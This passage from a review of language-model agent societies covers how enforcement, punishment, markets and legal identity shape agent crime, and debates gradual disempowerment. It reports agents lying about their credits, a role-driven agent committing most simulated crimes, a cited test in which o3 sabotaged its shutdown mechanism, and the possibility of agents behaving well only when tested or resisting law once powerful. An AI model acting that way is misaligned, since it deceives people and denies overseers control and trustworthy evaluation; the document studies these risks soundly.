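The mixed town shows that a model's crime rate can depend on its surroundings. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Some of that drop may come from their roles, since the mixed town had only three Grok agents and its most combative role went to Gemini. Surroundings may also have led Kade, a Claude agent, to commit crimes. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, but committed no other crimes in 4,122 actions. Kade had a reason to retaliate and could get no remedy from the police station.

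### Rebuilding the town

*Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, examines what happens when someone does enforce the rules. The code of Emergence World is not public, so they rebuilt the town from its published prompts, roles, constitution and logs. Their version had ten agents and 39 possible actions. Each run lasted two or three simulated days, and energy fell five times as fast as in the original. Every agent ran on a newer Grok model because the original model was no longer available.

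The researchers carried out 79 runs in four studies and registered their hypotheses and methods before each study's main runs. A town counted as collapsed if fewer than five of its ten agents were alive at the end. The researchers counted intimidation as a crime, along with punching, theft and arson, and it made up most of the crime.

The first three studies compared up to five main versions of the town:

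- With no enforcement, crimes had no consequence, as in the original.
- With recording only, the program kept a signed record of every action, but nobody used it.
- With blocking, the program refused every attempted crime.
- With punishment and witness proof, agents could report crimes. The chance that a report succeeded came from police statistics in New South Wales, and ranged from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation.
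- With punishment and certain proof, the program looked up each reported crime in the signed record, so every genuine report succeeded.

The amount of crime in the rebuilt town was partly a design choice. Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted the town in trial runs until it behaved like the violent Grok town. From the second study on, they also rewarded crime, choosing the lowest of three reward levels that produced at least ten crimes a day. Comparisons between versions of the town can still be informative, but the crime rate without enforcement is not evidence of how violent such agents naturally are.

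### What blocking changed

In the first study, each version had three towns that ran for three days. In the version that blocked crimes, the program refused all 87 attempts, so no crimes occurred. One of its three towns still collapsed, with three agents left alive. The others had died from lack of energy. Agents in this study often died with credits they could have spent on recharging, and the same pattern appears in the logs of Emergence World.

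Recording alone changed little. There were about 26 crimes with recording and 37 without any enforcement, but 33 of those 37 occurred in one town.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried allowing a limited amount of crime. They set a quota for each type of crime by multiplying Australian victimisation rates by 1, 10, 30 or 100, and the program blocked every crime above it. Looser quotas did not clearly make towns less stable. In one run, agents used up their quota for intimidation and turned to punching, so blocking one kind of harm may push agents towards another.

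The second study fixed most of the energy problem by warning agents earlier and recharging them automatically if they still had credits. Blocking was then the only version in which all five towns were stable. But a town counted as stable only if it had little or no crime, so this result does not show that blocking kept more agents alive.

It is also unclear whether blocking makes agents give up on crime. In the second study, agents attempted 37 crimes with blocking and committed 191 without enforcement. But in the first study, they made 87 blocked attempts, more than the number of crimes they committed when nothing stopped them.

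A program can block only what it can detect. In Claude's crime-free town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed it had some. The agents did this in ordinary messages, so a block on punching, theft and arson would not have stopped any of them. A ban on messages asking for help would have stopped the lies, but also the honest requests. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much such restrictions harm honest agents, and the four actions they blocked were all crimes.

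### Punishment with few reports

In the second study, towns with punishment had more crime than towns without it. Over five runs of each version, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with punishment and witness proof, and 260 with punishment and certain proof.

This is weak evidence that punishment causes crime, because the number of crimes varied widely between towns with identical rules. When proof was certain, one town had 2 crimes and another had 123.

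It is also a poor test of punishment, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did. They filed 43 reports under witness proof and 11 under certain proof. Agents committed 527 crimes across the ten towns, but only 28 reports led to a punishment.

The third study therefore let agents report from anywhere. It kept both kinds of punishment but had no version without enforcement, and each town ran for two days. Agents now reported about a third of crimes. When the signed record served as proof, 92 percent of reports succeeded, compared with 42 percent when proof depended on witnesses.

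There were 118 crimes in the towns with certain proof and 154 in the towns with witness proof. The towns were in five pairs, and both towns in a pair had the same random seed. In four of the pairs, the town with certain proof had fewer crimes. If the kind of proof made no difference, a result at least this favourable to certain proof would occur about 19 percent of the time.

Even if the difference is real, the proof itself may not have caused it. The prompts described enforcement accurately, so one group read that a reported crime "is always proven" and the other read only that it might be. The experiment didn't test the effect of reading about certain proof separately from the effect of facing it.

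### When crime still pays

As with the fines for colluding firms, punishment makes crime unprofitable only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. From the second study on, an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay for work. A proven report cost it 210. If *r* is the share of crimes that agents report and *d* is the chance that a report succeeds, the expected cost is

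210 × *r* × *d*

With certain proof, *d* is 1. Agents reported about 33 percent of crimes, so the expected cost of a crime was about 69 points, less than the gain of 80. With witness proof, *d* was 0.486 for intimidation, which lowered the expected cost to about 34 points.

Crime would stop being profitable if the chance of punishment exceeded 80/210, or 38 percent. With certain proof, agents would only have to report slightly more crimes than they did, but with witness proof they would have to report 78 percent. If the reporting rate stayed the same, the penalty would have to rise to about 240 points with certain proof and about 500 with witness proof.

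This calculation also explains why punishment had so little chance of working in the second study. When proof was certain, 11 of 260 crimes led to a punishment, so a penalty of 210 points meant an expected loss of about 9 points per crime.

But the agents may not have weighed gains against losses. In six pairs of towns, Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the benefits of Influence. Crime fell in three pairs and rose in three. If removing the reward for crime has no clear effect, a larger fine in Influence points might not have one either.

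### One agent and most of the crime

One agent, Anchor, committed 90 percent of the crimes in the second study and 86 percent in the third. Its role description, taken from Emergence World, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and listed physical confrontations as one method. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as further conflict, so an agent with this kind of role may see punishment as a sign of success.

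The table separates Anchor's crimes from everyone else's. Each row covers five towns, which ran for three days in the second study and two days in the third.

| Study and version | Anchor | The other nine agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Second, punishment with witness proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Second, punishment with certain proof | 251 | 9 | 260 |
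| Third, punishment with witness proof | 126 | 28 | 154 |
| Third, punishment with certain proof | 107 | 11 | 118 |

In the second study, the other nine agents committed fewer crimes with punishment than without it, and the fewest when proof was certain. The third study shows the same difference between the two kinds of proof. The numbers are small, but they are what we would expect if punishment deters ordinary agents but not a committed troublemaker. This pattern is not visible in the totals because Anchor committed most of the crimes.

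Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments in the third study. The median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one hour, or one turn. Anchor averaged about one crime every two hours across the ten towns, so punishment did not noticeably delay its next crime.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the lower crime when proof is certain to the other agents rather than Anchor, but their figures only partly support this. The other agents account for 17 of the 36 fewer crimes and Anchor for 19, although Anchor's drop from 126 to 107 could easily be chance.

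Punishment also did not undo the harm. The fishers who voted to put a greedy outsider's catch back in the lake could repair the damage, but an act of intimidation cannot be reversed. Reporting may also have been risky, because offenders later committed crimes against agents that had successfully reported them, 61 in the second study and 32 in the third. Some of these agents may simply have remained convenient targets, since the town had only ten residents.

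How widely the results apply depends on how unusual Anchor is. The agent in the same role committed no crimes in Claude's original town and three in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini. The role alone therefore does not explain Anchor's behaviour, and a different model in that role might have responded to punishment or committed no crimes.

The rebuilt town may also differ from the original Grok town, where five agents had committed crimes by the end of the first day, often in retaliation for each other's attacks. Punishment might work better where many agents offend occasionally, since occasional offenders seemed to respond to it in the rebuilt town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok as the hardest case, so their results are better evidence of whether blocking can withstand a determined offender than of how well punishment works in general.

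### Punishments that agents only read about

Language models can be highly sensitive to the mere description of a punishment. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model 10,000 profiles of imaginary people and asked what each would do when tempted to shoplift, attack someone in a bar or take part in prostitution. For each profile, the model made one choice from two legal options and one illegal one.

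The researchers varied the stated punishment over six levels. When the prompt said that people rarely got into trouble, the share of agents choosing crime rose sharply. From the fourth level up, where serious consequences were likely, no agent chose crime in any of the three situations.

This looks like strong deterrence, but the wording changed both the punishment's severity and its apparent likelihood, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Nobody offended twice or was punished. The profiles are closer to those of the nine other residents of the rebuilt town than to Anchor's, because they described people with ordinary backgrounds rather than a mission to create conflict.

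The amount of crime also depended heavily on the model. When punishment was not mentioned, Llama 3.3 chose assault for 12 percent of profiles from one country, and Qwen 2.5 chose it for 0.25 percent. The real annual rate there was 0.26 percent. Qwen's close match is hard to interpret because its figure is the share of profiles that offend when tempted, while the real rate counts recorded assaults in a whole population.

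### A dishonest enforcer

In the first three studies of the rebuilt town, a single honest program applied the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that much simpler software could have blocked the same crimes and kept an equally reliable record. In their fourth study, they divided the agents among three organisations and put one organisation in charge of enforcement. Every version of this study combined blocking with punishment and was run five times, for two days each time.

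When the organisation in charge was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to favour its own side, and its agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and imposed 55 sanctions on innocent agents from the other organisations. When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same dishonest organisation failed to commit any crimes or get any innocent agents convicted.

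These outcomes followed from the setup of each version, and the researchers had listed them in advance as checks that the software worked. The study therefore shows that one party's dishonesty does not have to corrupt enforcement if the others can verify it. It does not test what happens when two organisations are dishonest or when agents attack the record.

The researchers' interests also matter most here. Two of them designed the system that keeps the shared record, and all three designed the part that decides which actions are valid. They registered their plans in advance, published every run and reported predictions that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. But they chose the threats that their own system faced, and nobody else has repeated the studies yet.

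The agents' reactions to the dishonest enforcer were not built in. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected victims to stop reporting once they saw that complaints had no effect. No agent proposed removing any of the dishonest organisation's agents, which the rules allowed. Two days may be too short for agents to lose faith in an institution, but nothing suggests that they would have corrected this one by themselves.

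Agents in *Law in Silico* did become less willing to complain. In another part of that study, a company and three workers clashed over pay, hours and safety, while language models wrote laws and judged lawsuits. Wang and colleagues compared an honest legal system with a corrupt one, in which any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70 percent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. Over six runs of each system, workers filed an average of 7 lawsuits and the company 0.8 under the honest system, compared with 3.7 and 4.3 under the corrupt one.

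The workers' welfare also fell behind under corruption. Their average welfare was 58.8 without any legal system and 67.5 when laws could develop and the courts were honest. That difference is smaller than the variation within the lawless version, so the benefit of having courts is less certain than the change in who used them.

### An older simulation with a sovereign

Two years before the rebuilt town, a ruler of the kind Hobbes thought people needed emerged in a society of AI agents. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine GPT-3.5 agents some land and a little food. Each day, an agent could farm, trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim could fight back or submit. An agent that submitted became the robber's permanent subordinate and expected protection from other agents in return.

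In the main setting, all the agents eventually submitted to one ruler. Across 85 runs with varied agents and surroundings, robbery then fell from 39 to 4 percent of actions, and farming rose from 48 to 74 percent. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a move from Hobbes's war of all against all to a peaceful state.

The drop is large, but it was partly built into the program's rules. Submission was irreversible and subordinates could not refuse a robbery by their superior, so resisted robberies had to become rarer as more agents submitted. The ruler protected its subjects, but no law stopped it from robbing them.

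Dai and colleagues compared earlier and later days of the same runs, and the agents had gained experience by the time a ruler emerged. Agents with longer memories submitted sooner, which suggests that they were learning from past fights. To separate the ruler's effect from that learning, researchers would need matched runs in which agents had equally long memories but could not submit to anyone.

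## What the results can say about economies with legal systems

In several of these simulations, agents stopped depleting a resource or cheating each other once a program enforced a rule. Real economies have courts, police and regulators, so it is tempting to conclude that they would avoid the failures seen in simulations without rules. That conclusion needs five assumptions:

1. A simulation without institutions shows what agents do when no rules shape their behaviour.
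2. Real enforcement works about as well as simulated enforcement.
3. The simulated agents behave like the people or AI systems they represent.
4. The law can reach an AI agent as reliably as a program can reach an agent inside a simulation.
5. The legal system stays the same while AI agents take over more of the economy.

None of these holds in general.

### The rules of a market without institutions

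Chupilkin's market had no courts, fines or votes, yet its trading rule largely determined how well it worked. The four buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Their maximum combined gain was 120 per period, from three trades between the three buyers who valued the good most and the three sellers with the lowest costs. The table shows the percentage of that gain that agents achieved under each of five rules. When one side posts prices, each member of the other side accepts an offer or passes.

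| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 1.41 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 | 1.91 |

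Whether a call market helps Claude agents depends on the baseline, and either random bargaining or the double auction could pass for a market without institutions. The call market nearly doubles the agents' gains compared with random bargaining, from 33.2 to 63.8 percent, but reduces them compared with the double auction, from 81.4 to 63.8 percent.

The rule also affected who benefited. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the realised gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 percent when buyers did, apparently because the side that named the price made generous offers. A researcher who ran only one version might have concluded that the models favour one side. Bargaining pairs agreed on prices closest to the competitive level but realised the smallest share of the possible gains, so prices near that level are not evidence that a market works well.

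Chupilkin's program also completed every agreed trade. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that voluntary trade presupposes property and contract law. Chupilkin's market had the equivalent of both, perfectly enforced. Ng and Shen's marketplace had less of this protection, since an agent could take the goods and deliver nothing. Neither market can therefore show what agents would do without rules.

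### Two opposite mistakes

The simulations can lead readers to predict collapse in cases where a real government would intervene. Nobody could close GovSim's lake, but a government can set quotas, license boats or end the fishing season early. Private arrangements can help too. Hadfield and Koh note that trade grew before modern regulation existed, partly because merchants kept records of past conduct and formed clubs that could exclude cheats. But governments intervene only if someone with authority recognises the danger and acts, and Rehm's agents often voted down laws that might have saved their group.

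The opposite mistake is to predict safety because enforcement worked in a simulation. Enforcement in CoopEval was perfect and free, but real courts charge fees, can take years, make errors and sometimes favour the powerful. Each of these would weaken the contract in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector gains 1 point and owes the other player *p* points:

- If the victim has to pay to sue, small claims may never reach a court. A victim with an 80 percent chance of winning 2 points expects 1.6, so any higher cost stops the case.
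- If the court penalises a fraction *d* of defectors and, by mistake, a fraction *e* of cooperators, cooperation pays only when (*d* − *e*) × *p* exceeds 1. With a payment of 2, a court that penalises 70 percent of defectors and 25 percent of cooperators leaves defection more profitable.
- If judgments come late, some defectors will have disappeared or run out of money, which weakens the contract in the same way as failing to detect them.
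- If a defector can pay the judge *b* points to drop the case, defecting never costs more than *b*. When *b* is below 1, defection pays however large the official penalty is.

A larger penalty can make up for errors and delay, but it also harms honest players more when the court is wrong and makes a bribe more attractive. Capture can turn enforcement against those it is meant to protect, as when the dishonest organisation in the rebuilt town upheld no complaints about its own agents.

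The rebuilt town came closest to using real enforcement rates. A report of arson there had a 6.5 percent chance of succeeding, so even if every victim filed a report, the penalty would have to be more than 15 times the gain to deter arson.

Courts can also fail to identify the right person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on the legal identity of AI agents, mentions a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father. Neither man admitted paternity, and the court ordered both to pay child support.

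Real enforcement lies somewhere between none and perfect, but its results may fall outside the range between the results at those two extremes. In Bohnet, Frey and Huck's experiment, people kept a larger share of their contracts after enforcement became less likely. A researcher who has tested only the extremes therefore can't estimate the effect of a mediocre court by interpolating between them.

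### Agents as substitutes for people

Researchers use agent societies to learn about people and about AI agents that may soon trade on their own account. These aims require different checks. If the agents stand in for people, they have to behave like people and differ from each other as much as people do.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona". In a game where players choose a number, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people.

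Variation among people matters because a penalty deters only those who would gain less from breaking a rule than they would expect to lose. Suppose ten people would gain 10, 20 and so on up to 100 from breaking a rule, or 55 on average. An expected penalty of 45 deters four of them, and a penalty of 65 deters six. Ten copies of the average person would all break the rule at 45 and all obey it at 65, so raising the penalty would change the behaviour of all ten instead of two. Simulations in which every agent runs on the same model, as in GovSim, could exaggerate the effect of a rule in this way.

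Some questions can be studied with agents that vary little. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, neighbourhoods separate even when everyone has the same preferences. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers whose agents vary too little limit their claims to broad patterns of group behaviour. By that standard, such a simulation might support the claim that talking helps a group restrain itself, but not an estimate of how large a fine a particular fishery needs.

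A close match with human data can also be misleading. A language model's training data may include accounts of the events or experiments that researchers ask it to reproduce, and the model can sometimes recognise them even after researchers remove the identifying details. Ostrom's experiments have been in print for decades, so a model that reproduces their results may be repeating published findings.

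### Agents as economic actors

If AI agents will be the buyers, sellers and fishers in an economy, simulations can be informative about it even if the agents don't behave like people. Teo's Qwen agents did not respond to punishment as people do, which makes them poor substitutes for human subjects, but that result would be a useful warning to a company planning to deploy them.

Hadfield and Koh encourage economists to run experiments on AI agents to learn about the agents themselves. These experiments are cheaper than experiments with people, and researchers can make the stakes resemble those the agents would face in use. Hadfield and Koh expected that agents would not be able to tell a laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. If agents can tell the difference, they may behave well only during tests.

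To predict how AI agents will behave in a market, researchers have to test the model that will be used there, with the same instructions, tools and permissions, and against the kinds of agents it will meet. They also have to repeat the test whenever any of these changes, because small differences between agents can grow as they react to each other.

### A town where money stopped circulating

In a simulated town in Nepal, much went wrong for reasons other than missing laws. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) modelled the lakeside district of Pokhara with 100 language-model agents and 762 businesses. Agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set their prices and wages. Agents took no part in any government, but each had its own money, and the program recorded every payment.

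Regmi and colleagues compared towns with few tourists and towns where tourists arrived twelve times as often. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy towns, because more businesses made sales (458 instead of 304) and each took in about 3.07 times as much on average. Total wages rose by only 3 percent, which could be chance, so they fell from 90 to 20 percent of revenue. Owners changed about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 prices on their menus.

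Agents also spent little of the money given directly to them. In another version, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, and about 13 simulated days later they still held 96.7 percent of it. Two estimates suggest that they spent 3 to 4 percent of the grant, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. The agents might have spent more later, but the simulation ended too soon to find out.

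Owners already had the right to pay more and charge more, but they used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues say that prices were sticky partly because of the way the researchers built the menus. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but did not test this. A minimum wage might also have helped, or it might have had no more effect than the reminder.

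The software also limited how many conversations an agent could be in at once, which may have affected the results. Between 94 and 97 percent of invitations to talk failed, mainly because of this limit. Conversation helped Ostrom's subjects a great deal, so a limit like this could do as much harm as a missing law. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether wages would rise without the limit.

In the Pokhara simulation, changing the language model changed every measured outcome. Replacing a Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23 percent and made agents 62 percent more likely to move between wealth groups. Removing the agents' memory had no clear effect on the economy, though that comparison had only six pairs of runs. The dependence on the model is a serious problem if the simulated town is meant to represent people, because nothing about the people of Pokhara determines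 which model to use. For a town meant to represent AI agents, it suggests that a forecast may no longer be accurate after the next model release.

The length of the simulation also mattered. After two weeks, an agent's starting wealth predicted its final position almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means that nobody changed places. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single 26-week run. A rule that seems to leave inequality unchanged after two weeks may need longer to work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared ways of enforcing the law in towns that lasted only two or three days.

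### Who answers for an AI agent

In a simulation, the program can identify which agent took each action. When Ye and Steinhardt removed an agent, it could not come back under another name. Human societies had to create ways to identify people. Hadfield and Koh describe how China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax people, and how ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or enforce contracts in court. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh found that AI agents had no comparable registration system.

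One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But few legal systems hold people responsible for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent. Also, someone who appoints an agent is usually liable only for what it does within its authority, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" doesn't make clear how far that authority extends.

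Arbel and colleagues add that an agent's owner may be abroad, dead, penniless or impossible to find. Even a careful owner with plenty of money cannot watch every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having one. They compare the problem to the case of a shop employee who commits a murder. Holding the employer liable is sometimes justified, but the law must also be able to punish the employee.

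The algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", is a proposed kind of company that AI agents would run and people would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public register would name its owners. Each legally binding action would need a digital certificate. The agent in charge could give other agents limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.

If an A-corp harmed someone, a court could seize its money and computing power. Its agents would need both to pursue their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid breaking the law and to share control only with agents that want the same things. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and eventually disappear.

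This works only if the threat of losing resources changes what agents do. CoopEval's agents responded to payments, but punishment did not deter Anchor, the rebuilt town's most persistent offender. In reply to critics, Arbel and colleagues argue that punishment can deter AI agents even if they can't fear it, as long as they pursue goals and adjust to obstacles. But Anchor may have been pursuing a goal that punishment did not obstruct.

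A court also cannot seize more than an A-corp owns. If an A-corp gains $1,000 by breaking the law and has a one-in-four chance of losing everything in court, the threat outweighs the gain only if it owns more than $4,000. If its agents split the business into ten A-corps with $400 each, none has enough to lose. Arbel and colleagues expect trading partners to avoid A-corps that could not pay for the harm they might cause. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and some buyers prefer sellers that nobody can trace. Arbel and colleagues would therefore make registration compulsory and require businesses to check it, as banks check their customers.

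Another objection is that an AI agent might obey the law until it had enough resources to resist it. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets more easily than hidden assets, and that other A-corps would want to protect a legal order they profit from. The first answer assumes a court could still overpower the A-corp when it turned hostile. The second assumes the other A-corps would gain more from the existing order than from joining the rebellion.

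### What happens when an agent is copied

People cannot duplicate themselves, so courts and legislatures have never had to decide whether a copy inherits the original's debts. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulated three possible answers. Sixteen AI providers planned routes for eight customers, and each provider had one exact copy of its planning skill. The table shows how the rules treated that copy.

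| | New supplier | Licensed skill | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the customer the work | The copy | A temporary agent with no account | The original and its copy jointly |
| Who receives the payment | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the work |
| Participants with accounts | 40 | 24 | 40 |

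All three versions completed the same 64 tasks, with identical routes and completion times. A court therefore could not have used a technical record of who computed what to determine who owed the work or who should have been paid.

Every task succeeded, so nobody had to pay for a failure. If a task had failed, the customer's chances of compensation would have depended on the rules. A new supplier might have had an empty account. The temporary agent never had an account and would have disappeared, and the provider that collected the payment would not have been obliged to do the work. Under joint responsibility, the customer could presumably have made a claim against either the original or its copy. Gurney and Morstatter do not claim that any of these arrangements is more efficient or realistic than the others.

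Copying also makes deterrence harder. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty keeps offending, so the law has to punish them as if they were one person.

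There is some evidence that language models distinguish between themselves and their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that the copy being shut down was their only one. The tests concerned shutdown rather than legal penalties, and the models may have been reacting to the wording.

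In the experiments on fines, expulsion and contracts, no agent could copy itself to escape a penalty. If a fisher could return under a new name for a fee, expulsion would never cost it more than that fee. A sanction that worked well on five fixed agents might have little effect on agents that could do this.

### Legal systems that change with the economy

All these proposals depend on courts and governments continuing to work for people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that even small, steady improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, for instance as workers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human work and thought, that need weakens, and governments may neglect their citizens even if no AI system has seized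 power.

A government that relies on taxes on wages loses revenue if it ruins its workers. If machines produce most of the income, the government could take the machines from their owners and keep nearly all of its revenue. Owning machines would therefore protect citizens less than being needed for work, because ownership depends on the state's willingness to uphold it.

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt this outcome. People would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from newly made copies could push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. The few people who lead governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep their power, and the gradual pace would give them time to act. The essay concludes that the argument is convincing only if AI systems have goals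 that people didn't intend or a small group of people gains most of the power. It estimates that either of these is about ten times as likely as AI disempowering everyone while doing what people want.

The replies about capital and taxes rely on the state continuing to enforce ownership and spend revenue on its citizens, which is what is in dispute. They are also less reassuring for people without savings. A worker who loses an investment can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot recover as easily. The point about leaders is stronger, since leaders would notice their own loss of power. But it protects the leaders, and the essay accepts that states might stop serving most other citizens.

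The same difficulty affects the A-corp proposal. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. They respond that governments could tax A-corps and that people could vote to restrict them, but those remedies work only while governments still answer to voters.

Markets can also stop serving people without anyone changing the law. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from the others. In every stable outcome, all production goes into making more AI and human consumption falls to zero. The result is a theorem about a simplified economy and does not estimate how likely this outcome is.

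*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment also tend to assume uninterrupted AI progress. Slower or uneven progress would give legislators more time to respond, but it would not restore the value of work that AI had already taken over.

The simulations can't settle this disagreement because the experimenters fixed how enforcement worked. The program that returns a greedy fisher's catch to the lake does not depend on the agents for food, taxes or votes, so it treats them the same however useful they are. Rehm's agents could write laws but could not change the voting system or the software that applied the laws. In *Law in Silico*, Wang and colleagues decided in advance how corrupt the courts would be.

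A better test would have judges that depend on the people they serve. For example, language-model agents could play judges whose budget comes partly from workers and partly from the owners of machines. The researchers would keep the written law the same while reducing the workers' contribution from 90 to 10 percent of the budget. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers should win fewer cases as their contribution falls. Another version could give the workers shares in the machines, which should protect them if the replies about capital are right. This version would be a fair test only if the judges could take those shares away.
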